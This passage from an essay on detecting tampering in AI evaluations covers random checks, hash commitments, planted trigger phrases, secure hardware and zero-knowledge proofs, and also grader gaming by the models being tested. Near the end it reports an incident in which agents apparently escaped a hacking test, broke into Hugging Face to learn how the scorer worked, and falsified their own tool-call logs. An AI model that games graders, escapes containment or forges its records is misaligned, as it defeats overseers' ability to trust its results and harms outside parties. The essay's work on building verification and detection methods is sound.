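These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered record they check. If the inspector spots only half of them, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598. When graders mislabel 2% of replies by accident, 299 checks will turn up about six wrong labels in an untouched file, so one wrong label is no longer a sign of tampering. The evaluator then has to compare the error rate with that of honest graders.

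A matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since the commitment, so it can't rule out earlier manipulation. A supplier who relabels 38 successes and then hashes the file will pass every hash check, though another grader could still notice that the labels contradict the replies. If the supplier also replaced the replies, that inspection would find nothing. A record that the supplier deleted before hashing can never be drawn for inspection.

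The commitment should therefore come as early as possible. The machine that runs the model could send the evaluator a numbered hash of each reply as soon as it is produced, before anyone grades it. Dropping an embarrassing result would then leave a gap in the numbering. The evaluator also needs a single register of commitments. Otherwise a supplier could commit to 30 versions of a file and later mention only the best.

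### Planted items with secret answers

To detect whether a model trained on test items, Cheng and colleagues planted trigger phrases in benchmarks, with secret, randomly chosen answers. A model that hasn't trained on them matches those answers only by chance, so the binomial distribution gives an exact false positive rate. Random checks can't detect this kind of training because it leaves the test items intact.

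One phrase isn't enough. With a single phrase and ten options, two of the five models in the experiments matched the secret answer before they had trained on the items, so an evaluator who relied on that phrase would have falsely accused both. Requiring seven matches out of eight reduces the risk of a false accusation to less than one in a million.

The method also works when there are no answer options. For Alpaca, a collection of open-ended instructions, Cheng and colleagues sorted replies into ten groups, nine defined by set opening phrases, such as "Thank you for your question!", and one for everything else, and randomly assigned each trigger phrase to a group. After one pass of training on the items, four of the five models matched all six planted answers. Llama-2 matched only four, but a model that hadn't been trained on the items would match at least four with a probability of only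 0.127%. With eight trigger phrases, Llama-2 still matched four, and the probability rose to 0.5% (printed as 5.02% in the paper, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). On MMLU-Pro, larger test sets could generally support more trigger phrases, probably because each phrase then appears in enough items for a model to learn it.

The guarantee covers only false accusations. Cheng and colleagues don't claim to catch every model that trained on a benchmark, because a model may fail to learn the planted answers and a developer may try to remove them. They argue that having to remove them would at least make cheating take more resources. The phrases also can't be added to a benchmark that is already public.

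The same idea can test a grader that the supplier controls. Suppose the evaluator has 40 replies and randomly labels 20 as coming from the supplier's model and the other 20 as coming from a rival's. If an honest grader judges only the content, its pass rates for the two groups should differ only by chance. If 24 replies pass and 17 of them carry the supplier's name, the probability that an honest grader would favour the supplier at least that much is about 0.15%. The calculation is exact, like Cheng and colleagues', because the evaluator did the randomising. The evaluator doesn't need to know how strict the grader should be.

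Planted items and other disguised checks work only if the supplier can't recognise them, so evaluators shouldn't reuse a set of planted items that a supplier may have identified. In the grading test, the supplier might recognise its own model's style whatever name is on the reply.

### Collecting the data again

Re-collection doesn't depend on anything in the supplier's file, so it works equally well whether the supplier forged, relabelled, deleted or selected its records. In the running example, the honest attack success rate is 8% and the supplier's 1,000 records show 4.2%. An evaluator who independently runs 500 similar attacks has roughly a 90% chance of finding a rate that differs significantly from the supplier's at the 5% level.

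The drawback is that two honest red teams can also get different rates. The evaluator can rule out this explanation by running a random sample of the supplier's own prompts on a copy of the model that the evaluator controls. That would detect false outcomes, but it wouldn't reveal whether the supplier left out its best attacks. It also requires the supplier to hand over the weights or let the evaluator onto its premises.

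Governments have begun to offer re-collection as a service. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AITE, a programme that tests models in an isolated environment, on datasets hidden from their developers, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). It initially covers models that analyse images. Keeping the data secret greatly reduces the risk of test-set leakage, and the developer no longer runs the test. But a developer could still submit a different model from the one it sells, and outsiders have to trust NIST because they can't inspect the data.

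### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, which includes a hash of the program. If that program loads the model, runs the test and hashes all its inputs and outputs, an evaluator can check, without seeing the weights, that a particular model gave particular answers.

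Secure hardware is fast enough to be practical for a full evaluation. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and had almost no effect with larger models and longer texts.

Attestation is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used such access and equipment costing under $1,000 to forge attestations. A developer who tests a model in its own data centre has this access, so an attestation from a machine in an independent data centre is much stronger evidence than one from the developer's own.

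Even a genuine attestation covers only what happened inside the chip. The answer keys may be wrong, the red-team prompts may be weak, and the supplier may have run the program ten times and reported one run. Evaluators can guard against unreported runs by having the program register each run with an outside party before the run starts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first commits to the model's weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights give that output for that input. Anyone can verify the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The developer can also include the grading program, so that the proof covers the final score.

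Producing the proofs is the slowest step. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take about ten days. zkGPT (2025) took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Today's leading models are far larger than either, so proving a full set of their answers would probably take too long to be practical.

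Random checks can reduce the time spent on proofs. The developer commits to all its answers, the evaluator picks 299 of them at random, and the developer proves only those. At 15 minutes each, this takes about three days, however many answers there are, and it gives a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of them. If the sample includes a false answer, the evaluator will almost certainly detect it, because the chance that anyone could produce a valid proof for it is negligible.

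The proof has much the same gaps as secure hardware. It doesn't show that the items were absent from the training data, that the answer keys are right, or that customers get the committed model. Human grading can't be proved this way. The method also doesn't work well for agents, because much of what determines their score happens in other programs and on other machines. The developer would need to prove what those did as well, or the evaluator would need to run them.

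### When the tested model tampers with the test

These methods all treat the supplier as the adversary, but a capable model can corrupt its own evaluation even when the supplier is honest. In a December 2025 analysis of agents' test logs, NIST distinguishes two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on the internet. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring, for example by adding code that works only for the specific tests.

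*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied an early version of this problem. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. In a simple case from its data, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first instead. The function passes tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so both measurements are positive even though the function is wrong.

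"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" presents four datasets in which a false success has the same positive measurements as a real one. One contains short programs that may remove a diamond from a virtual vault, and another contains stories about an AI system that may fake its profits. The other two concern edited texts and the correctness of code. A detector gets a trusted set of easy cases, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they are sometimes wrong. It has to rank real successes above false ones.

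Some of the detectors read a language model's internal activations. The one that did best on the stories and the edited texts learned from failed tampering. If one measurement indicates that the diamond is there and another indicates that it isn't, something has probably interfered. The detector learns what the model's activations look like in these cases, then looks for the same pattern in cases where all the measurements agree.

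On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The results section says that none of them came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but the summary table says that all four did. On the stories, the best technique was far from perfect, and some of the baselines ranked false successes above real ones. On code correctness, the most realistic of the four tasks, the simple baselines did better than most of the new techniques, and nothing came close to the detector trained on the true answers.

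These results come from small models and artificial data, and Roger and colleagues generated the tampering themselves instead of training a model to do it. Looking for inconsistent measurements is still useful. Suppose a model that tries to fake a result has an 80% chance of faking each of three independent measurements. It fakes all three in 51% of attempts, and in 48% the measurements contradict each other, which an evaluator can see without access to the model's activations. The measurements have to be independent, because tampering with one log can corrupt every test that reads it.

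More recent work mostly looks for tampering in transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. NIST had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had language models score each one using a list of known forms of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. This method depends on the transcripts being accurate.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, where Roger and colleagues did their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that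 the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. In more than 7% of them, the agent had falsified some of its own tool calls, so the record didn't match what had happened. Every case METR found was a small, obvious trial of the technique. But METR's automated search missed some known cases, and it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR guesses that a grader would have used transcripts like the ones METR reviewed. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

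Other evaluators could copy METR's check for missing records. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. METR drew 100 of the messages at random, looked in its transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Tracing all 100 would put the lower 95% confidence limit on coverage at about 97%. The check can't detect an agent whose transcript and messages are both missing, for the same reason that capture–recapture misses weaknesses neither team can find.

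When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator access to a system running it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but can't rule it out. If a separate machine had committed to the board's contents by storing a hash of them every hour, anyone could now check whether earlier messages had changed.

METR also depended on OpenAI for most of its evidence. OpenAI assembled the transcripts, attested that they were unredacted, and could remove non-public information from the published review. After METR pointed out gaps in the first set of transcripts, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, and METR says that, except where noted, the redacted material was not important to its conclusions. METR had so much text to review that it had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It describes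 these AI analysts as often unreliable. An evaluator in this position could add transcripts with known tampering to measure how often the AI reviewer notices it, and use an unrelated model as a second reader.

The incident also suggests that evaluators could detect cheating by planting tasks that can't be solved honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. A pass on an impossible task is evidence of cheating or of a broken grader. An evaluator who plants 20 impossible tasks has a 96% chance of catching a model that fakes a pass on 15% of such tasks. However, impossible tasks may provoke the behaviour they are meant to detect, so they belong only in tests with strong containment. In the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

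The log has to come from a system that the tested model can't reach. The program that carries out the model's commands should run outside the model's environment, sign each record with a key that the model can't access, and immediately send it to separate storage. With this setup, METR could have relied on the transcripts instead of searching them for signs of forgery.

### Official guidance

Official guidance focuses more on cheating by models than on dishonesty by suppliers. NIST recommends tasks and scoring functions that resist gaming or subversion by the model under test. It also recommends that evaluators share their transcripts so that others can spot cheating and confirm that the conditions were consistent. Benchmark developers, it says, should consider giving out solutions only on request. Sharing transcripts helps against a careless evaluator, but a dishonest one could publish altered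 transcripts unless an outside party holds an earlier commitment to the originals.

NIST has also drafted a broader document, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It is voluntary guidance meant to make testing more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

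The UK AI Security Institute created Inspect, the open-source software on which NIST built its transcript reviewer. It also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes that published a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document excludes red-team testing of safeguards, even when automated, and tests of agents, which are the two areas where forged records are hardest to notice. It does say that many of its practices apply to agent tests.

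The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a random check. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to report on models that could pose systemic risks. Their reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. Developers also agree to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and to take steps to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming.

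Five samples are enough to show a reader what an evaluation looked like, but not to detect tampering. If a developer had relabelled 38 of 1,000 attacks, five random records would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. The developer also chooses the samples, so it could leave out any that looked wrong. The AI Office could fix both problems under its existing right to ask for more. It would first have the developer commit to the complete log, and would then choose a few hundred record numbers itself.
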